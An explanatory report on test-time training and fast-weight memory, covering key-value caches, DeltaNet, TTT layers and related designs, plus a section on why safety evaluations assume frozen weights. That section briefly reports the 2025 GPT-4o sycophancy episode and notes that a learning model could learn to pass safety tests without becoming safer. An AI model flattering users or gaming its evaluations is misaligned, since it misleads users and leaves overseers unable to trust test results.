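# Test-time training and fast-weight memory: when using a model also changes its weights

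## What a language model changes in use, and what it keeps

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It predicts one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and a program appends each token to the text before the model predicts the next. Each prediction depends on the text so far and on the model's parameters, several billion numbers that its developer set beforehand by training the network on an enormous amount of writing. In ordinary chatbots, these parameters don't change with use. Test-time training and fast-weight memory are two overlapping families of methods that change some of the parameters, or a store that works like parameters, while the model is processing a user's input.

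Updating a model's weights during use is appealing because the model could keep what it learns. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), notes that an agent that works out a difficult request today usually starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow. The worry is that developers' current safety testing relies on the weights staying fixed.

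### Weights, activations and context

"Weights" is the everyday word for parameters. Meta's Llama-3-70B has about 70 billion of them, which take up 140 gigabytes, or two bytes each (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*). Most are entries in large matrices. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers representing the current token, multiplies it by the layer's matrices and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, depend on the input, so the model computes new ones for every token. It discards nearly all of them as soon as it has made its prediction.

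Whatever a model can recite without help, such as the capital of France, comes from its weights. For anything else it needs the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. The window holds up to a million tokens on Anthropic's current models, and Anthropic compares it to a "working memory". That comparison can mislead because nothing inside the model keeps a conversation between messages. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a program that talks to Claude, the company's model, normally resends the entire conversation with every new message, which is how a chatbot can refer to earlier remarks. An optional feature keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers instead, where it expires five minutes after the last request.

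Memory features that span several chats work in much the same way. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, software has looked up the name and placed it in the context, without changing the model's weights.

### The key-value cache

Processing a long transcript from scratch for every new token would waste a great deal of computation, and serving software avoids it by saving some of the activations. In an attention layer, the part of the network that lets one token draw on earlier ones, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query *q* with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the similarities into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions. With the keys stacked into a matrix *K*, the values into *V*, and *d* the length of a key, the output is

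softmax(*q K*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the server computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. The cache grows by one entry per token in every attention layer. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, and each stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value is 128 numbers of two bytes, so each token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. Singh calculates that a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes of memory on top of the weights.

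A cache can outlive the request that produced it. On its recent models, OpenAI keeps the cache for the beginning of a prompt for at least 30 minutes by default, and for at least 12 hours if a customer pays more, so that later requests opening with the same text don't have to process it again. Such a cache is memory only in a thin sense, because it contributes nothing that the text would not. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) states that restoring a saved cache and appending a question is mathematically identical to processing the same text and question afresh, given the same weights, token positions and attention rules, and ignoring rounding. The paper proposes that a personal assistant keep a cache of every session, perhaps for months. It estimates that the caches for a user who produces 30,000 tokens a day would take up between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes a year, compared with 49 megabytes for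 the raw text. The text would remain the authoritative record, and if a cache went missing the model would read the text again.

### The recurrent state

Many recent models replace some attention layers with layers that keep a recurrent state of constant size, usually a set of matrices. At each token, the layer scales down the values in the state, adds a contribution from the token's key and value, and then uses the token's query to read the result. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 models, which alternate these layers with ordinary attention. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, has 69 constant-size layers and 24 layers whose cache grows with the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that the constant-size state takes more memory than the growing cache only for texts shorter than about 8,000 tokens.

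Because its state stays a constant size, the layer can no longer look up an individual token. Developers of the serving software vLLM (2026) note that these states contain no individual tokens, only a summary of everything so far. The state is a matrix, and the layer reads it by multiplying a query by it. The layer uses its weights in the same way, so researchers call such a matrix "fast weights".

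A session is one continuous use of a model, such as a conversation or a task. By the time a session ends, a standard deployment has already discarded the activations. It deletes the recurrent state and the cache immediately or within hours, and leaves the weights unchanged. The transcript may be stored for years, but it has no effect on the model until a program puts it back into a context.

### One gradient step

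Training changes weights by gradient steps, and the methods in question here use the same operation during use. A model with a single weight is enough to show it. Let the model multiply its input by *w*, and let *w* be 0.5. For the input 2 it returns 1. Suppose the right answer was 3. A common measure of the error, the loss, is the square of the difference:

(1 − 3)² = 4.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes. For this model it equals 2 × input × (output − target), which is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. A gradient step moves *w* against the gradient by a small multiple of it, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1,

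*w* = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3.

The model now returns 2.6 for the input 2, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 0.16. A second step would raise *w* to 1.46 and the output to 2.92.

In a language model, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the gradient has billions of components instead of one. The procedure is otherwise the same, and the toy model already shows two effects that matter later. First, the step changed the outputs for inputs that weren't in the training example: for the input 5, the model used to return 2.5 and now returns 6.5. If 2.5 was correct, the model has lost something it could do before, which on a larger scale is called catastrophic forgetting. Second, nobody can tell from the new weight of 1.3 alone that it used to be 0.5, or which example changed it, so undoing the step requires a saved copy of the old value.

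### LoRA, a change that stays separate

Copying and retraining billions of weights for each new purpose costs a lot, so developers often train a small addition to them instead. The most common technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, their product has the same shape as *W*, but together they contain only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Gradient steps then change only *A* and *B*. *B* usually starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins (*BaLoRA*, 2026). Hu and colleagues, who introduced the technique in *LoRA* (2021), cut the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights,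 by a factor of up to 10,000.

Developers like LoRA for its small size, but its separateness from the original weights matters more to whether a change lasts. An operator can store *A* and *B* in a separate file, load them for one customer and not another, or delete them to recover the original model. This becomes harder once someone adds *BA* into *W* and keeps only the sum, which is also standard practice because it makes the model faster to run.

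### Transient shifts and persistent changes

A user asks a chatbot to answer in rhyme, and it does so for the rest of the conversation. The next day, in a new chat, it answers in prose. This is a transient shift, a change in behavior that a prompt causes and that disappears with the prompt. The shift can be drastic, and a model can do real harm within a single session, but each new session starts from the same state.

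A persistent change to a model alters its behavior in later sessions that have nothing to do with what caused the change. For example, on April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their impulsive decisions, without being asked and in conversations on any subject. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28, and the full switch took about a day.

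OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had used as an extra training signal. Use of the model therefore did affect its weights, but slowly, after a training run, a round of tests and a decision to launch. OpenAI's first remedy, the night before the rollback, was to edit the system prompt, the text that an operator places ahead of every conversation. That edit changed no weights but still affected later sessions, so it is debatable whether a change should be classed as transient or persistent by where it is stored or by how long it lasts.

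### What a safety test takes for granted

Before OpenAI launches a model, it runs automated tests, has experts try the model by hand, checks it for dangerous capabilities and shows it to a small share of users. Other large developers do something similar, and government institutes add their own tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing gets little attention, but the other steps depend on it, because test results are useful to users only if they get the same model the testers had.

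A model's behavior is a function of its weights θ and its context *x*. Testers try many values of *x* with θ held fixed. Users will supply contexts that no tester thought of, which is a familiar weakness of testing, but the model will still have the θ that was tested.

Anthropic, for example, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights behind an existing model name and that any new version gets a new name. The service as a whole is only approximately fixed. According to the same document, the surrounding systems, including safety classifiers and the software that picks each token, can change and can cause small differences in behavior.

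The machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan has given several versions of a talk about this dependence since 2025. The slides for one version, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2026), start with the model card, a document in which a developer reports a model's test results at release. She argues that those tests examine a static model, so no one can assume the results still hold once the model changes after deployment. The same applies to the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which developers carry out before release at great expense. Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. Current tests cost far too much to repeat that often.

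Besides being expensive, repeated testing can teach a model that is still learning to pass the tests without making it any safer. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, suggest switching learning off at intervals and measuring the model as it then stands. This keeps the model from learning from the tests, but testing remains expensive, and the expense multiplies if each user's copy learns separately.

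*Position* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by trial and error, questions whether a fixed model is safer. It grants that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively, but objects that the world keeps changing, so the system either degrades or needs people to intervene. The objection has some force, although no one can test a language model exhaustively, fixed or not. The GPT-4o update was faulty even though it went through OpenAI's whole procedure and its automated tests generally looked good. Fixed weights gave the company a more modest benefit, since everyone was using the same faulty version and OpenAI could return to the previous one.

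People who use a tested model also rely on its weights staying the same. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a released model gathers a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to break it, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those documents describe a different model. The paper argues that this "loss of certification", more than computing time, is the main drawback of letting a deployed model learn.

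With ordinary updates, developers take on that burden occasionally, on a date they choose. A model that takes gradient steps during use could impose it in every session. If the changes persist, the thousandth session runs on θ plus whatever the first 999 left behind, although testers evaluated only θ. If the system discards the changes after each session, the next one may start from θ again. Changing the parameters during use therefore raises the question of whether developers can still assume a fixed, tested model.

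## Fast weights: a memory made of connection strengths

Fast weights are an old way of changing a model's parameters during use, and probably the most common one today. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units of a network, and it multiplies the activation that one unit passes to the other. Ordinary weights, called slow weights, are fixed after training. Fast weights change as the model processes its input, and they can be either parameters or a matrix that a layer uses like parameters. In most current designs, the slow weights determine what is written to the fast weights, so ordinary training also shapes how the model uses this memory.

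### The first fast-weight networks

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection two weights and let the network use their sum. The slow weight held long-term knowledge. The fast weight changed more quickly but lost 1 percent of its size after every update, so it faded towards zero unless further learning renewed it.

Their experiment was about repairing old memories. They trained a small network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns until it knew all of them. Training it on five new pairs then damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained the network on just ten of the original 100, the other 90 at first improved almost as much as those ten. Many connections help store each pair, so correcting a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values. The fast weights temporarily cancel the damage, and when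 they decay, the network can recall the newer pairs again.

Hinton and Plaut used ordinary training for both kinds of weight, though, which requires the correct answer for every example. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, trained one network to write the weights of another. At each time step, a slow network receives the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network. Gradient descent trains only the slow network. After training, the fast weights keep changing with the input, without anyone supplying correct answers. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, consider earlier proposals to have lacked this learned way of writing weights.

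In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) tested the same system on remembering where a car is parked. The owner parked in one of three slots, and the slow network received the slot's name for a single time step, amid random distracting inputs. Some time later, the fast network received the signal WHERE-IS-MY-CAR? and had to name the slot. The fast network had one input and three outputs, so the whole memory was three weights. Within 6,000 time steps, the slow network learned to strengthen the connection to the correct slot's output.

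A slow network can easily control three weights with a separate output for each, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would require a million. Schmidhuber's alternative was to give the slow network one output for each of the layer's input and output units, 2,000 in all, and to change each weight by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. Most later fast-weight layers update their weights this way.

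Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, added a fast-weight memory to a recurrent network. At each step, the network multiplied every fast weight by 0.95, then added half the product of the current activations of the two units it connected. In one test, the network read a string of letters and digits such as c9k8j3f1 and then, given the letter c, had to answer 9. With 20 recurrent units, it was wrong 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.8 percent for an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the period. With 100 units, neither network made mistakes, so the advantage of fast weights was that they let a small network store more. Twenty units hold only 20 numbers, but the connections among them hold 400.

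### The outer-product write

In a current fast-weight layer the memory is a matrix *S*. For each token the slow weights compute a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, as they do in attention. The outer product *v k*ᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of *v* times the *j*-th number of *k*. To write, the layer adds this matrix to its memory:

*S*′ = *S* + *v k*ᵀ.

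Reading the memory means multiplying it by the query, *S q*. For one stored pair, (*v k*ᵀ) *q* equals *v* (*k*ᵀ*q*), where *k*ᵀ*q* is a single number that measures how similar the key and the query are. If both have length 1, a query identical to the key gives 1 and returns *v*, while a perpendicular query gives 0 and returns nothing. After many writes, reading returns the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the similarity between its key and the query.

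This is nearly what attention does, apart from the softmax that turns the similarities into shares. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed what happens without the softmax. Matrix multiplication gives the same result however one groups the factors, so

(*q K*ᵀ) *V* = *q* (*K*ᵀ*V*).

The left side compares the query with every earlier key, so it needs the whole key-value cache. On the right, the product *K*ᵀ*V* is the sum of all the outer products so far. This sum is the matrix *S* with rows and columns exchanged, and it stays the same size however long the text gets. Other researchers had already used this regrouping to build "linear transformers" that save memory and computing time, usually with a simpler similarity function in place of the softmax. Schlag and colleagues pointed out that, apart from a division that normalizes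 the output, linear transformers were the fast-weight networks of the early 1990s.

The connection also exposed a limit on how much such a layer can store. If keys are *d* numbers long, at most *d* of them can be perpendicular to one another. With more keys than that, some must overlap, so recalling one value also brings back parts of others. A plain sum includes these weaker matches, which a softmax can suppress.

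Leakage begins even earlier if the keys overlap. Take an empty memory with keys and values of two numbers, and store *v*₁ = (2, 1) under *k*₁ = (1, 0). The matrix then has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and querying with *k*₁ correctly returns (2, 1). Now store *v*₂ = (0, 3) under *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their similarity is 0.6. The rows become (2, 0) and (2.8, 2.4), and querying with *k*₁ now returns (2, 2.8), which is *v*₁ plus 0.6 times *v*₂. Querying with *k*₂ also returns the wrong value, (1.2, 3.6) instead of (0, 3).

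### The delta rule

Schlag and colleagues proposed that the layer check its memory before writing. It reads what the matrix currently returns for the new key, *S k*, and stores only the difference from the value it should return:

*S*′ = *S* + β (*v* − *S k*) *k*ᵀ.

The slow weights compute the write strength β for each token, and in the original version it lies between 0 and 1. This update rule is the delta rule, which engineers have used since 1960 to train simple networks. The layer that uses it is called DeltaNet.

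The rule is one gradient step on the error of recall. The loss is half the squared distance between what the memory returns and what it should return, ½‖*S k* − *v*‖². Changing the weight in row *i* and column *j* affects only the *i*-th output, at a rate equal to the *j*-th number of the key *k*, so the derivative for that weight is the error in output *i* times that number. These derivatives form the matrix (*S k* − *v*) *k*ᵀ, and subtracting β times this matrix from *S*, where β is the learning rate, gives the formula above. The single weight in the introduction changed by the same rule, with β = 0.2 (twice the learning rate given there, because of the factor ½ in this loss).

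If the key has length 1, the step moves the recalled value a fraction β of the way to *v*, so with β = 1 the recalled value becomes exactly *v*. In the example, the memory returns (1.2, 0.6) for *k*₂ before the second write. Subtracting this from *v*₂ gives (−1.2, 2.4). Adding the outer product of that difference with *k*₂ to the memory gives a matrix with rows (1.28, −0.96) and (2.44, 1.92), which returns *v*₂ = (0, 3) for *k*₂.

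Reading *k*₁, however, returns (1.28, 2.44) instead of (2, 1), which is only slightly closer than with the plain write. The delta rule guarantees a correct reading only for the newest pair. A matrix with the rows (2, −1.5) and (1, 3) would return both values exactly, so space isn't the problem, but one gradient step per pair doesn't produce that matrix. A second pass over both pairs would bring the reading of *k*₁ to (1.74, 1.52), and further passes would bring it closer still, but a model normally reads a text only once.

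The correction still helps in practice. Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet has consistently outperformed the plain write in language modeling, games and several other kinds of task. DeltaNet can also track whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even, if the slow weights can set β as high as 2. Writing the value zero to a key with β = 2 reverses the sign of whatever the memory holds under that key, so a layer can keep track by doing this at every 1. According to Irie and Gershman, layers that only add to the state and scale it down fail at this task.

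### Gated DeltaNet

DeltaNet corrects one key at a time, which becomes a handicap when the text changes subject and most of the memory is out of date. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forgetting gate, a number α between 0 and 1 that the slow weights also compute from the input. The layer first multiplies the whole memory by α and then applies the delta rule to what remains:

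*S*′ = α*S* + β (*v* − α*S k*) *k*ᵀ.

With α near 1 this is the ordinary delta rule, and with α near 0 it erases the matrix before writing. If α were 0.5 at the second write of the example, *k*₂ would still return exactly (0, 3), while *k*₁ would return (0.64, 2.12). If α were 0, *k*₁ would return (0, 1.8). Nothing of *v*₁ would be left, but *k*₁ would still retrieve part of *v*₂ because the keys overlap.

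Yang and colleagues compared three designs in models with 1.3 billion parameters: DeltaNet, which has no gate; Mamba2, which has a gate but uses the plain write; and their own Gated DeltaNet. When the models had to find a pass key in 8,000 tokens of text, DeltaNet succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 percent and Mamba2 30.4 percent. In another test, they had to find a number in 4,000 tokens, and Gated DeltaNet succeeded 92.2 percent of the time, Mamba2 56.2 percent and DeltaNet 18.6 percent. Adding the gate to DeltaNet thus lowered its score by 7 points in the first test and raised it by about 74 in the second. Gated DeltaNet still had the limits of a fixed-size memory, and its score fell to 29.6 percent when the number test used 8,000 tokens. These tests don't measure how far such gates limit accumulated change over longer periods.

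### Fast weights in widely used models

Developers have dealt with the weak recall by combining fast-weight layers with ordinary attention. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such hybrid, Qwen3.5-4B, which runs on a phone to operate apps. It has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 heads, which are parallel units, each with its own fast-weight matrix, so the model updates 768 matrices at every token.

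The state of all 24 layers takes up 50.25 MiB per sequence. The attention layers add 32 KiB of cache per token, so their cache outgrows the state after roughly 1,600 tokens. On a typical phone task, the slow weights are much bigger than either. In the compressed version that Chen and colleagues use, the phone reads 2.9 gigabytes of them for each token it generates.

Much larger models use the same kind of layer. *DASC* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists two open-weight hybrids from 2026: Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. The Kimi models use a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, in which each number of the key has its own forgetting gate, so one part of a matrix can fade while another stays. The ratio of fast-weight layers to attention layers is similar across model sizes. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, has 36 fast-weight layers and 12 attention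 layers, and Kimi Linear, with 48 billion, has 20 and 7.

It's less clear how much these models depend on their fast weights. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear texts that contained a hidden fact, then erased part of the models' stored memory before asking for the fact. Setting the attention cache to zero reduced accuracy from 100 percent to 0, while setting the fast weights to zero reduced it by at most one percentage point. Simple lookup evidently relies on the attention layers. Yu and colleagues caution against generalizing from this, since they found that the fast weights matter for tasks that involve several keys, combining information or reasoning.

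These models already rewrite some of their weights at every token. Developers still test them in the usual way because the fast-weight matrices normally start at zero for each new sequence. The slow weights and the text then determine every later value, apart from rounding, so testing fixed slow weights on varied text also tests the fast weights. The formulas would work equally well with a matrix left over from someone's earlier session, but the model would then no longer start from the state used in testing.

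### Is the key-value cache a fast weight?

A transformer's key-value cache is arguably a form of fast weights. A two-layer network multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention does the same to the query, with the stored keys and values as the two matrices and the softmax as the nonlinear function. The cache can therefore be seen as the weights of a small network that gains a hidden unit with every token. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, call it a fast memory that transformers externalize.

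*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) derives both the cache and the matrix from one procedure, in which a layer trains a small inner model to predict each value from its key. The procedure yields DeltaNet if the inner model is a matrix, and ordinary attention if it is a kernel estimator, a method that keeps all its examples and averages over those most like the query.

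The cache doesn't meet the other half of the definition, however, because the model never rewrites its entries, whereas each write to a matrix changes the numbers that hold everything else stored there. A server can therefore cut a cache back to any earlier token, but it can return a matrix to an earlier point only by loading a saved copy or processing the text again. It makes sense to keep the two apart here because this report is about what changes and what can be undone.

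The distinction is about storage, though, which doesn't always affect behavior. Ba and colleagues proved that reading their decaying matrix is exactly equivalent to comparing the current activations with every earlier set and giving older sets less weight. For short sequences, the comparison takes less computation, so their simulations could use a list of past activations instead of building the matrix. A softmax breaks this equivalence, which is why nobody can simply convert the cache of an ordinary transformer into a matrix of constant size.

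### Does gradient descent have to do the writing?

One could also restrict the term "weight" to numbers set by gradient descent. Slow weights would qualify, and so would DeltaNet's state, because each write to it is a gradient step. The plain write seems different, since it adds an outer product without computing an error.

The plain write is also a gradient step, but on a different loss. Irie and Gershman list a loss for each update rule they survey, and for the plain write it is −*v*ᵀ*S k*, which falls as the recalled value lines up better with *v*. Its gradient is −*v k*ᵀ, so a step with learning rate 1 adds *v k*ᵀ. This loss has no minimum, so storing the same pair twice makes the memory return 2*v*. The delta rule avoids this because its squared error does have a minimum, and it stops changing the matrix once recall is right.

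The gradient test is nearly useless as a boundary because any change *D* to a matrix *S*, however the model arrived at it, is a gradient step on some loss. That loss is minus the sum of the products of corresponding entries in *D* and *S*. A stricter test could require an error measured against a known right answer, but it would exclude Schmidhuber's fast network, whose weights changed according to the slow network's output.

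Slow weights, the ones set by ordinary training, also store patterns as a sum. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each step adds an outer product of an error signal and a training input, so the finished weights are the initial ones plus the sum of these products. The layer reads the stored patterns by their similarity to its current input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to rewrite a trained layer as attention over its training examples, and to show which of them contributed to a given prediction. Slow weights differ from fast weights in when the patterns are written and how long they last.

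## Test-time training layers: a hidden state that is itself a model

A fast-weight matrix is about the simplest model there is. Reading it takes one multiplication, and each token changes it by one gradient step. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the gradient step but replaced the matrix with a model chosen by the designer, such as a small neural network. They called this a test-time training (TTT) layer, where "test time" means any use of a model after training. A recurrent layer has to compress thousands of tokens into a state of fixed size, and ordinary training does something similar on a much larger scale when it compresses a good part of the internet into a model's weights.

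### What happens to one token

A TTT layer stands where a network would otherwise have an attention layer. It contains a small inner model *f* with weights *W*, and these weights are the layer's entire memory of the text. Each token arrives as a list of numbers *x*. The layer multiplies *x* by three matrices to get a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, as attention does. It then treats the token as a training example, with the key as the input and the value as the right answer. The loss is the squared distance between the inner model's output and the value:

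ℓ(*W*; *x*) = ‖*f*(*k*; *W*) − *v*‖².

The layer takes one gradient step on this loss,

*W*′ = *W* − η∇ℓ(*W*; *x*),

and its output is the updated model's prediction for the query, *f*(*q*; *W*′). The next token starts from *W*′. If *f* only multiplies its input by a matrix, this procedure is the delta rule.

The inner model needs no labeled data, because the layer computes the targets from each token. In the simplest version that Sun and colleagues describe, the inner model learns to reconstruct each token from a corrupted copy, so it stores whatever the token contains, whether or not that helps the network predict text. The three matrices make the task adjustable. The value matrix determines what information the layer stores, the key matrix determines what that information is stored under, and the query matrix determines what the layer looks up. Training sets all three so that the network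 as a whole predicts the next token well.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Two kinds of learning are therefore going on, one inside the other. The inner loop is the series of updates to *W* while the layer reads one text. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the whole network, and it sets everything else:

| Parameters | Role | During use |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | weights of the inner model, which store the text so far | change with every token |
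| *W*₀ | value of *W* at the start of every text | fixed |
| key, value and query matrices | define the exercise | fixed |
| learning-rate weights | compute η for each token | fixed, although η itself varies |
| rest of the network | everything outside the TTT layers | fixed |

The inner loop also runs during training, updating *W* as the network reads a training text. The outer loop measures how well the network predicted each next token, then adjusts the parameters the inner loop leaves fixed, so that the inner updates become more useful. This requires computing how the result of a gradient step depends on the parameters that shaped the step, or taking "gradients of gradients". After training, only the inner loop runs.

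*Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the fast weights return to their learned starting value, *W*₀, between sequences. Two users who open a conversation with the same model both start from *W*₀, whatever either wrote the day before. Ordinary testing therefore still covers the updates, as it does for fast-weight matrices that start at zero.

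### How one batch step gives linear attention

Computing the updates in order is slow because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step. The layer could instead compute the gradients for all tokens in parallel at the starting weights *W*₀ and add them up. Sun and colleagues proved that for a linear inner model starting at zero, this makes the TTT layer equivalent to linear attention, the softmax-free attention that linear transformers use.

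The proof is short. If *f*(*k*; *W*) = *W k*, the gradient of the loss is 2(*W k* − *v*) *k*ᵀ. At *W* = 0 the model predicts zero for every key, so the gradient is just −2*v k*ᵀ. With a learning rate of ½, a step on the first *t* tokens gives

*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ,

which is the sum that the plain write builds up. The two pairs from the worked example in the previous section show the difference between the procedures. When the layer computes both gradients at zero, it arrives at the plain write's matrix, with rows (2, 0) and (2.8, 2.4). When it takes the second gradient after the first step, it arrives at the delta rule's, with rows (1.28, −0.96) and (2.44, 1.92). The data, loss and learning rate are the same in both cases.

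Sun and colleagues compromised by computing the gradients for each group of 16 tokens at the same weights. They tested the effect in models with 125 million parameters, using perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Linear attention and the equivalent TTT layer both scored 15.23, as the proof implies. Normalizing the inner model's output and adding its input back in lowered perplexity to 14.05. Updating the weights every 16 tokens, instead of computing all 2,048 gradients at the initial weights, lowered it further to 12.35, the largest improvement from any single change.

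They tested two inner models in networks of up to 1.3 billion parameters. TTT-Linear uses a matrix, and TTT-MLP uses a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. On texts of 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear was about as good as Mamba, a widely used recurrent design, and at 8,000 tokens both TTT versions were better. On books of 32,000 tokens, both TTT versions kept improving to the end, while Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. TTT-MLP seemed more promising for long texts, but it was slow because the hardware had to keep moving its larger state in and out of memory.

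### Large-chunk TTT

Earlier TTT layers were slow because a graphics processor computes much faster than it can load numbers from memory, and these layers did too little arithmetic with each number to keep it busy. In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) calculate that a layer that processes 16 tokens at a time can do at most 16 operations per byte, while an Nvidia H100 processor needs about 290 to be fully occupied. Earlier layers often used less than 5 percent of the hardware's capacity.

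Large-chunk TTT, or LaCT, updates the weights once every 2,048 to one million tokens. This raised hardware utilization to as much as 70 percent and made much larger memories practical. In the largest version, fast weights made up 40 percent of the model's parameters, compared with 0.1 to 5 percent in earlier methods. The inner model is a network with three weight matrices. After each update, the layer rescales the weights to a fixed size so that they don't grow without limit.

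The drawback of large chunks is that the weights change only at the end of each one, so the fast weights can't carry a name from the first line of a 4,000-token chunk to its last line. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the fast-weight memory as "blind to intra-chunk history". Zhang and colleagues therefore added sliding-window attention, which lets each token also draw directly on the most recent few thousand tokens.

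Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 760 million and 3 billion parameters on sequences of 32,768 tokens. Late in the sequence, LaCT predicted text better than DeltaNet with the same sliding window. The size of the memory mattered a great deal. With a small, linear inner model, LaCT did worse than a comparable recurrent layer that updates at every token. Images suit large chunks better than text does, since image tokens have no natural reading order. LaCT took 1.4 seconds to process 48 photographs of an object (196,000 tokens) before drawing it from new angles, while full attention took 16.1 seconds for comparable quality. The team also converted a video model with 14 billion parameters to use LaCT.

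### In-Place TTT

All these layers are new components, so using them normally means training a model from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses weights that a trained model already has. Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP, which in current models has three matrices. In-Place TTT keeps the first two fixed and turns the last one, the down projection, into fast weights. These start at their pretrained values, so the same weights store both knowledge from training and information from the current text.

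For each token, the first two matrices produce a list of activations *z*, which serves as the key. The value *v* comes from the tokens that follow, mainly the next one. After each chunk of 512 or 1,024 tokens, the layer adds η *v z*ᵀ to the down projection for every token in the chunk. Suppose the text contains "Ilse Marwick" and "Ilse" appears again several chunks later. The activations resemble the earlier ones, so the stored product adds some of the value for "Marwick" to the output, which makes that word a more likely prediction. Feng and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this raises the score of the correct next token. Storing the current token instead, as TTT layers usually do, has almost no such effect. A related method, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), uses the network's own internal state at the next position as the value.

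The method still requires some retraining, because the outer loop has to teach the model to work with changing weights. Feng and colleagues trained a modified version of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 35 billion more tokens, and gave an unmodified copy the same extra training. They compared the two on RULER, a set of tests that require finding and combining information in long texts. The modified model scored 78.7 percent at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3 for the unmodified copy, and 77.0 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 74.8. At 4,000 tokens the unmodified copy was slightly ahead, with 96.6 against 96.1. The method raised the scores of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens.

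These gains are modest, but the method shows that test-time training doesn't need a separate memory. Halfway through a document, some of the model's ordinary weight matrices differ from the released file because the updates have added to them. Nothing in the updates makes these additions fade, so they remain until the software resets the matrices to their pretrained values at the start of the next document.

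### TTT-E2E

In the designs so far, the inner loop trains on a substitute task that training has made useful. In TTT-E2E (short for end-to-end), Tandon and colleagues instead use the network's error in predicting the next token, the same loss as in ordinary training. The model reads 1,000 tokens, predicting each one before seeing it, and then takes a gradient step on its average error. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so older tokens can influence the model only through its weights.

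Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change during use. Tandon and colleagues found that also changing the attention layers made training unstable, and that changing fewer blocks left too little capacity for long texts. Each block with a changing MLP also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in training. In a model with 760 million parameters, about 88 million change.

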